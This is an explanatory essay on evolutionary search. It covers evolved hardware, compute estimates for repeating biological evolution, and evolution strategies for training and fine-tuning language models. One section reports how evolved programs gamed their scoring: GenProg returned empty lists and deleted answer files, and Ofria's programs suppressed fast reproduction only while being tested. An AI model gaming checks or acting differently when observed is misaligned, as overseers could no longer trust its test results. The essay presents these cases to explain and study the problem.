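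Discover magazine reports that Inman Harvey, Thompson's co-author on the companion paper, thought people can't analyse how evolved robots work and will therefore find it easier to regard them as conscious. Thompson didn't accept this. The tone circuit supports a weaker claim, since two specialists with good equipment explained most of a device with 32 working cells, but not its most important component. The effort needed to analyse a much larger device is a more serious worry than any absolute barrier to analysis.

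### An oscillator that became a radio

Engineers find it hard to study the inside of an FPGA because they can't attach instruments to individual cells. So Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, built a board with plug-in components and programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. The goal of one experiment was a 25 kHz oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors. Conventional oscillators get their timing from a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge escapes.

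Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that 10 of 20 runs produced oscillators with frequencies within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored highly although their signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. These appear to have worked as radio receivers, picking up and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial. Each measurement lasted two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to pass for the output of a real oscillator.

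The scoring rule made this possible. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so rewarding only the right frequency had given the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. Rewarding this intermediate step worked, as in Worden's example of the sense organ, but it also favoured amplifiers that never became oscillators.

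Bird and Layzell could explain the radios better than the circuits that oscillated as intended. A receiver of this kind needs an input that draws almost no current, and they confirmed that the radios had one by showing that the output voltage rose when someone held a hand near the board. But they had difficulty explaining how the successful oscillators worked. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected didn't oscillate.

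Other circuits from the same laboratory relied on equipment that nobody had considered part of the experiment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because it gave them a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They started again when the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if it set the switches in a different order. The researchers think the circuits may have depended on electric charge left by one particular order of switching.

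### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Such surprises also occur in pure software. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for their stories, received 90 and published 32. The stories show how widely the behavior a score rewards can differ from what the researchers intended. Because they were chosen as the best of those submitted, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

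Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to learn to walk and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The early winners were tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to gain extra distance. Sims fixed this by letting each creature fall and come to rest before measuring its speed.

Another example concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. In one test, the faulty program sorted lists incorrectly, and the score depended on whether its output was in order. GenProg found a repair that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In a different experiment, the score depended on how each program's output compared with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and others then received perfect scores.

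Charles Ofria wanted to keep mutations from making self-copying computer programs reproduce faster, so he tested every new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The average speed of reproduction rose anyway, because programs had evolved that reproduced normally in the main environment but not in the test, where the inputs were different. When Ofria made the inputs the same, programs evolved that used their speed-enhancing abilities only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test.

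None of these results required anything like an intention to deceive. Ofria's test removed fast programs whose speed showed up in it and spared those whose speed happened not to, just as an antibiotic spares resistant bacteria. Still, the outcome is evidence against the idea that testing can replace understanding. Candidates selected by a test tend to become good at passing it, so the designer needs an independent way to check what else they do.

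The stories are much less mysterious than the tone circuit. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that people can often understand such results afterwards, and warn that this makes it easy to underestimate how surprising they were at the time. Known physics explains why a tower that falls over moves quickly, for example. In these cases the researchers failed to predict the result, but they could explain it once they saw it.

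### Why selection favours tangled designs

Human designers need to understand a device while they are building it. According to Thompson, they do this by breaking the device into smaller parts, restricting how the parts can affect each other, and then doing the same within each part. To design Thompson's circuit on paper, an engineer would have had to consider the detailed electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon at once, which isn't practical.

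Designers usually make a circuit easier to understand by dividing it into modules. Thirty-two cells form 496 pairs, and in an unrestricted circuit any of these pairs might interact. If a designer groups the cells into four modules of eight, there are 28 pairs within each module and six pairs of modules, which leaves 118 relationships to understand. The designer can also study one module at a time.

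A fitness function that measures only behaviour gives two circuits the same score if they distinguish the tones equally well, even if one is built in neat modules and the other is a tangle. There are many more ways to connect cells in a tangle than in modules, so random variation will usually produce a tangle. Layzell gives the example of an evolved circuit that divides sound between two loudspeakers, one for high notes and one for low. Engineers would normally build two independent filters, but the evolved circuit had numerous connections between its two halves because nothing had selected against them.

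Selection on a physical device adds a second difficulty, because it can favour any effect that influences the score, including effects that designers ignore, can't measure or have never noticed. Such effects were much of the reason the tone circuit and the oscillators were so hard to explain. A complete diagram of the connections can't fully explain a device that also relies on stray charge or a nearby soldering iron.

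Selection may encourage one form of simplicity, though. Thompson notes that genetic algorithms sometimes favour circuits that mutations are less likely to damage, and that this may be why so few of the cells were essential. If every bit in a working cell matters, then at his mutation rate a circuit that uses all 100 cells escapes harmful mutations in about 7% of its offspring, while one that uses 32 cells escapes them in about 42%. This is a reason to expect evolved circuits to be small, but not to expect their parts to have separate functions.

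### Designs that people can read

Researchers can make evolved designs easier to understand by restricting the search. For example, they can evolve circuits in a simulation, where the software defines all the physics and can display the signal at any point. Layzell describes an oscillator that Thompson evolved this way from simulated gates with delays of about a billionth of a second. It oscillated at 4 kHz, which again seemed far too slow for such fast components. This time, analysis showed that the circuit combined two fast oscillations with almost the same frequency, and their small difference produced a slow beat, as two slightly mistuned piano strings do.

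Researchers can also encode the candidates so that they resemble conventional designs. Layzell mentions one encoding that favours the layouts engineers normally use and another that encourages the repetition of useful building blocks. Both make the search space smaller or more familiar, but they may exclude the designs that made evolution attractive. Thompson objected that methods suited to human designers might even steer the search in directions where small improvements are harder to find. Bird and Layzell say that restricted circuits are easier to understand, but that a restricted search would never have turned an oscillator into a radio.

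How much designers lose through these restrictions depends on what they want from the search. If they hope to discover a new physical effect, the restrictions may prevent the search from finding it. If they want a better algorithm, they lose much less, because software that runs correctly on one computer should run correctly on another and doesn't normally depend on stray charge in the chip.

Evolved source code is easier still to examine, at least when it's short. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose the changes, produces ordinary code that a programmer can read. Reading the code also makes it easier to catch a program that scores well without doing what its designers intended, since an instruction to return an empty list is much easier to find than an accidental aerial. But a programmer may be able to follow every line of a long program and still not know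 why the program as a whole works.

Gradient descent also produces systems that are hard to understand. Its neural networks can have billions of parameters, and nobody can fully explain how the largest ones work. Their training rewards accurate output, much as Thompson's score rewarded a difference in voltage, and neither method requires a separate part for each ability. People who reject evolutionary search because they couldn't understand the result would also have to reject most of modern AI.

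A neural network, whether trained or evolved, is easier to study than Thompson's circuit in one respect, because researchers can copy it exactly, record every number it computes, change any of those numbers and run it again with the same input. Thompson and Layzell sometimes destroyed the behaviour they wanted to study by connecting a wire to measure it.

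## What it would cost to repeat evolution on computers

People can study an evolved neural network only if someone can run the search that produces it. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on computers being able to match natural selection, and Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much computing power that would take.

Their estimate is in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second, whereas estimates for training AI systems are in FLOP, the total number of operations. A machine that runs at 10^16 FLOPS for a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

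### Neurons times operations times years

Shulman and Bostrom leave evolution before nervous systems out of their estimate. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, even though much of natural selection may have gone toward producing them. Scoring the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary search. Scoring a candidate mind probably means simulating its brain while it develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of organisms.

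About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has almost a million neurons, a fruit fly about 100,000, and many smaller insects perhaps a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, a deliberately high guess, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and small crustaceans, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

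The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The last column of this table multiplies by a billion, because the computer has to get through a billion years of evolution in one year:

| Type of model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for 10^25 neurons | FLOPS for a billion years in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
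| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^28 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | about 10^31 | about 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times too low, apparently because of a slip. At 10^31 FLOPS, a simulation could perform only one operation per neuron about every 17 minutes, and the paper mentions no model that needs so little computation.

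Correcting the lower end of the published range strengthens the paper's conclusion. The most powerful supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would make computers about 10^15 times faster, which would almost reach the published lower end but would still be a thousand times short of the corrected one.

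Over a year, the published range comes to 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total, and the corrected lower end is 3 × 10^41. A slower computer could do the same total work over a longer period.

### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, using the algorithms of 2020. She compared the task with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computation a human brain performs in its first 32 years, about 10^24 FLOP. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation all animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

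She multiplies three rough numbers to get 10^41 FLOP. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds down to 10^16. She assumes that our average ancestor's nervous system was like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10,000 operations per second, or roughly one per second for each connection between its neurons. She also assumes that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time.

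An estimate of the computation needed to evolve human intelligence can be based on nematodes because there are so many of them. By Cotra's figures, all the nematodes alive today perform about 10^25 operations per second, slightly more than the 7 × 10^24 performed by seven billion human brains. The human total was much smaller for most of history, when there were far fewer people or none.

Shulman and Bostrom's least computationally demanding model also gives 10^25 operations per second, but its agreement with Cotra's estimate is partly luck. They assume many neurons that each perform one operation per second, while Cotra assumes fewer neurons that each perform more. If her worms had 302 neurons each, like a well-studied species of nematode, they would have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, each performing about 33 operations per second. Simulating the same worms with the electrically realistic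 model would take about 4 × 10^45 FLOP. The two estimates support each other only if a very crude simulation of a neuron is good enough.

Cotra gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast and says it is the one she has thought about least. She treats it mainly as an upper bound, and thinks there is about a 90% chance that 2020 algorithms could produce transformative AI with that much computation or less. She also considers 75% defensible.

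### The distance from today's training runs

The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Estimates for the closed models of 2026 are scarce. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion operations, or just under 10^27, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training computation from its performance on tests. But an error of a factor of three would hardly matter here, so 10^27 is a good enough starting point.

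According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, which is 0.7 powers of ten. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 per year. The table shows how long each rate would take to close the gap:

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Powers of ten above 10^27 | Years at 5× per year | Years at 2.5× per year |
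|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as published | 3 × 10^38 | 11.5 | 16 | 29 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 14 | 20 | 35 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected | 3 × 10^41 | 14.5 | 21 | 36 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 | 24.5 | 35 | 62 |

Shulman and Bostrom thought this would take more than a century, not twenty years, because they extrapolated improvements in computers. The fivefold growth also comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity is growing by a factor of only about 3.3 per year, so single runs can't grow fivefold every year indefinitely.

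Developers would run out of money before they reached Cotra's figure. Training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 per year, which would multiply them by about 76 billion over twenty years. If a large run costs $100 million today, then in about 11 years a single run would cost more than the world's present annual output and still fall short of Cotra's figure by a factor of more than a million. If developers instead kept their spending constant and relied on chips' performance per dollar improving by 49% per year, they would need about 80 years.

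### How much engineers could save

These totals assume that engineers would copy evolution's waste along with its results. Much of natural selection was driven by things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. A better brain also uses more energy and may take longer to mature, so it doesn't always improve an animal's chances of reproducing, especially if the animal is likely to die young. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and evolution has no mechanism for predicting a mutation's effects from those of a similar one. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid most of this waste fairly easily.

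Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, because their size depended on how many animals the environment could feed. In a single population of 10^21 worms, with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, every possible single-letter change would occur about three trillion times per generation. A program that never loses an improvement needs to find it only once, so it could use a population a trillion times smaller. That population would still produce each change about three times per generation, with a trillionth of the computation.

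But large populations also produce more combinations of changes. Two particular changes would occur together in about 11,000 of the 10^21 worms in each generation, but only about once every 90 million generations in the smaller population. If the path to intelligence includes steps that require two changes at once, most of the saving disappears. Real nematodes also belong to many species, so evolution often tested the same change in different genomes.

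Better tests could save more computation. Shulman and Bostrom think measuring an animal's competence may take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for its whole life. If a five-minute test could replace a year of simulated life, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 100,000. Designers could also arrange tests of intelligence in order of difficulty, so that small improvements always raise the score. But Cotra's report suggests that the crucial ability may be learning itself, and nobody can test whether a candidate masters a new skill over several months without giving it several months of experience. She thinks each trial could plausibly require anywhere from a second to several years of experience.

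Together, the smaller population and the shorter test would reduce Cotra's total to about 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of what today's largest training runs use. Developers would then already have more than enough compute to evolve a human-level mind, which is a reason to suspect that at least one of the two reductions is too optimistic.

Shulman and Bostrom leave open how much computation could be saved. For all they know, they write, it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). At the corrected lower end of their range, saving five orders would leave a gap that would take about 14 years to close at the present fivefold growth, and saving ten would leave one that would take about six. Saving 25 would let an ordinary gaming computer repeat evolution in less than a day. At the upper end, saving 25 would only reduce the computation needed to that of today's largest training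 runs.

### What the neuron counts leave out

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the environment would have to be simulated as well as the neurons, because what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses. Even a program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. He doesn't know how detailed the environment would have to be. His rough yardsticks are the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer of about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere.

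Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculate that running the hardware for either simulation for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is negligible next to 10^41 FLOP, but it covers only one copy of the simulation, and the anchor includes 10^21 animals. At Cotra's figure of 10^25 operations per second for all the brains, one copy of Minecraft for every 50 million worms would take as much computation as the brains. If every worm had its own copy, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The environment could therefore account for a negligible share of the computation or nearly all of it, depending on how many animals can share a copy.

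Shulman and Bostrom expect a simple, artificial environment to work better than a copy of nature, since designers could build it to reward abstract reasoning instead of quick reflexes. They also consider letting robots evolve in the real world, which would need no simulation. But their evolution couldn't run faster than real time, so important steps might take millions of years. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and made little progress. They also noticed that an estimate for a smaller, simpler world is based on guesses about what might have been enough, and no longer on what evolution actually did.

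The highest estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* by the blogger Meandering Moose, who argues for simulating molecules because evolution changes DNA. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the calculation starts with 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to include other organisms and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^60 FLOP. They consider the factor of a million arbitrary and one operation per atom per second far too few. It's also hard to see why every atom in every body should have mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

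Another approach estimates how much computation Earth's energy could have supported. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Ege Erdil, who starts from the 4 × 10^24 joules Earth receives from the Sun each year and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. He allows for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that evolution didn't use, and arrives at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replace the physical minimum with the efficiency of the human brain and get an upper bound of about 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

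That bound is uncertain. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, so the lower figure is correct only if less than a millionth of the energy counts. Simulating a process on a computer may also take more energy than the process itself uses, in which case Earth's energy doesn't limit what a simulation would require.

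Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, points out that a search also needs a space of designs to search. Evolution could vary how brains are wired, how signals feed back and how the wiring changes during life, and she thinks nobody yet knows how to specify such a space. If engineers choose one that contains no workable design, no amount of computation will help. The selection effect discussed earlier could also raise the amount of computation needed, by up to six orders of magnitude on Erdil's estimate, because the count covers only Earth, where evolution did produce intelligence.

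### What a forecaster can do with the number

Yudkowsky rejects this whole way of forecasting. Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052, but he expects it sooner, according to *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the dispute. He argues that progress depends on new kinds of algorithm, so the computation needed to reach a goal with old methods is a poor guide to when people will reach it. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat the review's analogy of a Victorian scientist who tries to predict spaceships by extrapolating the size of ships. Yudkowsky's critics reply that researchers tend to find better algorithms soon after they get more computing power, so computation remains a useful guide.

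Present AI systems give his objection some support. By Cotra's figures, a training run of 10^27 FLOP uses less computation than the world's nematodes perform in two minutes. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar comparison for GPT-4 and found it hard to take the anchor seriously, given how much more the model could do than a worm. But developers trained these models with gradient descent, mostly on text written by people whose brains had already evolved. The models' success suggests that AI doesn't require anything like 10^41 FLOP, but it doesn't reduce the computation that evolutionary search itself would need.

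The anchor is therefore a poor basis for a date. An error of ten orders of magnitude, which is easy to make here, shifts the date by 14 years if training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, and by almost 60 years if the only improvement is cheaper chips. Sempere thinks his own objection should change most people's forecasts by only 0.1% to 10%.

Cotra's estimate that repeating evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP is useful for testing other claims. Anyone who expects to evolve human-level intelligence from scratch on today's computers has to explain how the search could use about a hundred trillion times less computation than that. If chips kept improving at their present rate until 2100, a budget that now buys 10^27 FLOP would buy more than 10^39, and the search would need to be less than a hundred times more efficient than evolution. Anyone who thinks the search will remain unaffordable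 for the rest of the century therefore has to argue that chips will stop improving long before then, that engineers can't achieve even that modest gain in efficiency, or that repeating evolution would take far more than 10^41 FLOP.

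## Why gradient descent, not evolution, trained today's AI

Today's AI systems needed far less computation than Cotra's evolution anchor, partly because they learned from text people had written and partly because of the training method. An evolutionary search gets only the candidate's score from each evaluation. Gradient descent computes how the error would change with a small change in each parameter, which takes only about three times as much computation as an evaluation.

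### Slopes and scores

A simple network might have only two parameters, a and b. It multiplies its input by a, then multiplies the result by b. If the input is 2, a is 3 and b is 5, the intermediate result is 6 and the output is 30. If the right answer is 20, an evolutionary search measures this candidate's error as 10 and has to try other values of a and b to find what to change.

But the calculation already contains that information. Raising b by 1 would raise the output by 6, because b multiplies an intermediate result of 6. Raising a by 1 would raise the intermediate result by 2 and the output by 10. Both parameters should therefore go down, and a has the greater effect.

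Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating the slope of the error with respect to each parameter in a network. The program runs the network once and stores the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the error, layer by layer, reusing the slopes it has just calculated for the layer after each one. A single backward pass therefore gives all the slopes, whether the network has two parameters or a billion. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so a run that includes it takes about as much computation as three plain evaluations. Measuring the same slopes by changing a billion parameters one at a time would take a billion extra evaluations.

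### How the cost grows with the number of parameters

Suppose each parameter has one best value, and the error is the sum of the squared distances from those values. The fitness landscape is then a round bowl. A simple search that doesn't use slopes might pick a random direction, which changes all the parameters at once. It then scores a small step each way along that line. Because the bowl has a known shape, these two scores are enough to find the lowest point on the line. The search moves there and picks another direction.

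In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost at right angles to the direction of the lowest point. With d parameters, each line removes on average only 1/d of the remaining error. With ten parameters that is 10%, so after 44 lines about 1% of the error remains. In a round bowl, the slopes point straight at the lowest point, and gradient descent can reach it in one step:

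| Parameters | Lines needed to remove 99% of the error | Evaluations | Cost of one gradient step, in evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 88 | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 9,200 | about 3 |
| 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 9.2 billion | about 3 |

If each evaluation took a tenth of a second, the billion-parameter search would take 29 years and the gradient step a third of a second. Testing many directions at once would shorten the search but still require about as many evaluations.

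Real landscapes are not round, and gradient descent needs a great many steps to train a large network. This gives the search without slopes no advantage, because it has to cross the same landscape. A more important simplification is the assumption that every parameter matters equally, which may be wrong. Salimans and colleagues give the example of feeding a simple model each of its inputs twice, which doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder. The difficulty depends on the number of independent directions that affect the score. If only 1,000 directions do, the search in the table needs about 9,200 evaluations, even if the network has a billion parameters.

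### Evolution strategies on video games

Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used an old family of methods called evolution strategies. In each generation, their version makes many copies of one central network, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies. It then moves the central network towards the noise patterns that scored well and away from those that scored badly. This gives a rough estimate of the slopes from the scores alone.

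Computers can share this work with very little communication. If every machine has the random numbers the others are using, it can reconstruct their noise, so the machines only need to send each other scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and in ten minutes on 1,440 cores.

The team also trained networks to play 51 Atari games, which took about an hour per game on 720 processors. They compared the scores with published results for A3C, a leading algorithm of the time for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its behaviour. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Both methods used about the same total computation, but evolution strategies used a billion frames of play and A3C used 320 million.

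This result is much better than the round bowl suggests, partly because A3C didn't have exact slopes either. Nobody can run backpropagation through the rules of an Atari game, so reinforcement learning also has to estimate from random trials how the score depends on the network. It varies individual actions, and its estimate becomes noisier as the number of actions in a game grows. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by varying the network once per game. The experiment therefore compared two ways of estimating slopes from scores. Evolution strategies don't have this advantage when developers train a language model to predict text, because the slopes of the model's error can be calculated directly.

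### A genetic algorithm with four million parameters

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a plain genetic algorithm could train a large neural network without estimating gradients. Neuroevolution is the evolution of neural networks. Each generation had about a thousand networks, each with more than four million parameters. The best network survived unchanged into the next generation, and mutated copies of the top performers filled the other places, without crossover.

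On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm beat DQN on six, A3C on six and evolution strategies on six. Its scores rose in every game when it ran six times longer. But random search, which generates random networks and keeps the best one, also beat DQN on three of the games and A3C on six. In Frostbite, random search took less than an hour to find a network that scored 3,620 points, while DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training.

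Random networks that play some Atari games well are evidently common, so success on these games is weak evidence of ability on harder problems. The genetic algorithm outperformed random search on every game, so selection helped. But it took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies to teach the simulated humanoid to walk, and the result was slightly worse.

Such and colleagues could store an evolved network in a few thousand bytes, because they could rebuild it from a list of the random seeds that had produced its mutations. The search had set the network's four million parameters through only a few hundred or a few thousand choices.

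### Evolving the learning algorithm

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, evolved the program that learns a network's parameters rather than the parameters themselves. Each candidate program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from the correct answers. The team at Google allowed 65 mathematical operations of the kind people typically learn by the end of high school, and deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

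The search started with empty programs. It repeatedly picked ten programs at random, copied the best, mutated the copy and removed the oldest program. A mutation could add or delete an instruction, change one of its arguments or scramble a whole part of the program. Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on very small tasks. The main experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days, enough to test roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs at those speeds.

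Good programs were rare. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million did as well as a standard method, and those programs could use only the operations the task needed. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its lead grew on harder tasks.

In one experiment, the programs had to imitate small neural networks. When there was only one network to imitate, evolution produced a program with that network's parameters written into it. When there were 100, a program with fixed parameters could no longer succeed, and evolution produced one that learned by backpropagation. The researchers had made this result more likely by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program.

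They removed those restrictions for a second experiment, in which programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures. The best evolved program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a simple two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear method, both tuned with as much computation as the evolutionary search had used. All three are far simpler than modern image recognition systems, and the instructions available to the evolved program couldn't express some of those systems' crucial techniques.

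The winning program also learned by calculating a slope for each of its weights. Evolution had to discover only a few dozen instructions, which could then set any number of parameters by gradient descent. Biological evolution may have worked in a similar way, since it produced brains that learn and so didn't have to specify everything they know.

### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried using evolution strategies to fine-tune language models, which means training them further after their initial training on large amounts of text. Researchers had long assumed that evolution strategies couldn't work on these models, which have billions of parameters. The team added noise to every parameter and used only 30 noisy copies per generation.

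The main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers into a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table compares the accuracy of five of the seven models before fine-tuning, after the best of three reinforcement learning runs, and after evolution strategies:

| Model | Parameters | Before | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
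|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Later work supports the claim that the method works, but not the size of its lead. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that the method scored within three or four percentage points of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind most of the middle column. They couldn't reproduce the evolutionary method's large lead on Countdown, and suggest that differences in how the teams set up GRPO or measured performance may explain the discrepancy. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports accuracy similar to GRPO's.

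Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the method faster in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. Ordinary noise requires a separate random number for every parameter in every copy of a model, which graphics processors handle badly. Their version builds the noise for each table of parameters from one random column and one random row, so a 4,096 by 4,096 table takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 17 million. At large population sizes, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters.

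They then fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters for 12 hours on 32 processors. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition, but only from 11% to 13% on a third test. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) uses one evaluation per noise pattern, where Sarkar and colleagues used two. In the same training time, this gave better results in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse results in none.

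### Why thirty candidates can be enough

An estimate of the slopes from 30 random directions among seven billion is almost entirely noise. In theory, each step should move the model about √(7,000,000,000 / 30), or 15,000, times as far in irrelevant directions as towards better performance. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports the same ratio for fine-tuning.

In the round bowl, a sideways step also leads uphill, and the damage grows with the square of the step's length, so the search could take only tiny steps. But if the landscape is flat in nearly every direction, sideways steps are neutral mutations and do no harm. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* concludes that large random changes to a language model's parameters can leave its performance unaffected. Qiu and colleagues had suspected something similar, because earlier research had found that fine-tuning depends on surprisingly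 few independent directions.

Pretraining, the initial training on text, is probably the reason. A model that has read a lot of arithmetic doesn't have to learn what multiplication is to play Countdown. It may only have to use what it knows more consistently, which a few adjustments could achieve.

However, a direction that is flat for one task may not be flat for others. A long random walk through directions that don't affect Countdown could plausibly cause the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues describe, in which the model loses abilities it had before fine-tuning. But the evidence is mixed. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers, evolution strategies changed its general behaviour less than GRPO did. GRPO also sometimes learned to answer with short strings of nonsense symbols, while evolution strategies did not.

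Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved several capable models with an even smaller population of two candidates per generation, though they don't claim that two are always enough. The main danger is that both candidates get the same score, which provides no information to guide the search. *Hyper-ES* (2026) instead restricts the search to a small set of directions known to reduce the error, so it doesn't have to find them by chance.

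### Why this would not train a model from nothing

The fine-tuned models in the table still depended heavily on their pretraining. With the same number of evaluations, evolution strategies brought the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to 66.8% but the smallest one to only 14.4%.

An evolutionary search can contribute very little information to a model. Suppose the search runs for 1,000 generations of 30 candidates, and each candidate answers 200 questions. A score between 0 and 200 supplies at most 7.7 bits, so all 30,000 scores supply at most about 29 kilobytes. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so nearly everything useful in it must have been there before the search began.

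An untrained model would also score zero on almost any test of reasoning. If each of the 30 candidates had a one-in-a-million chance of getting a question right, all of them would score zero on 200 questions in about 994 of every 1,000 generations. A search that starts from an untrained model therefore needs a test that rewards tiny improvements, such as how well the model predicts the next character of a text. But predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, facts and reasoning, so many more directions are likely to matter.

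Sarkar and colleagues used evolutionary search to train a very small language model, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The population of two did much worse than the larger ones. The largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, slightly better than the 3.58 of a similar-sized network trained by a basic form of gradient descent on the same amount of data. But it took about 180 times as many processor hours. Both results are poor by modern standards, since large language models score below one bit per character on ordinary English text.

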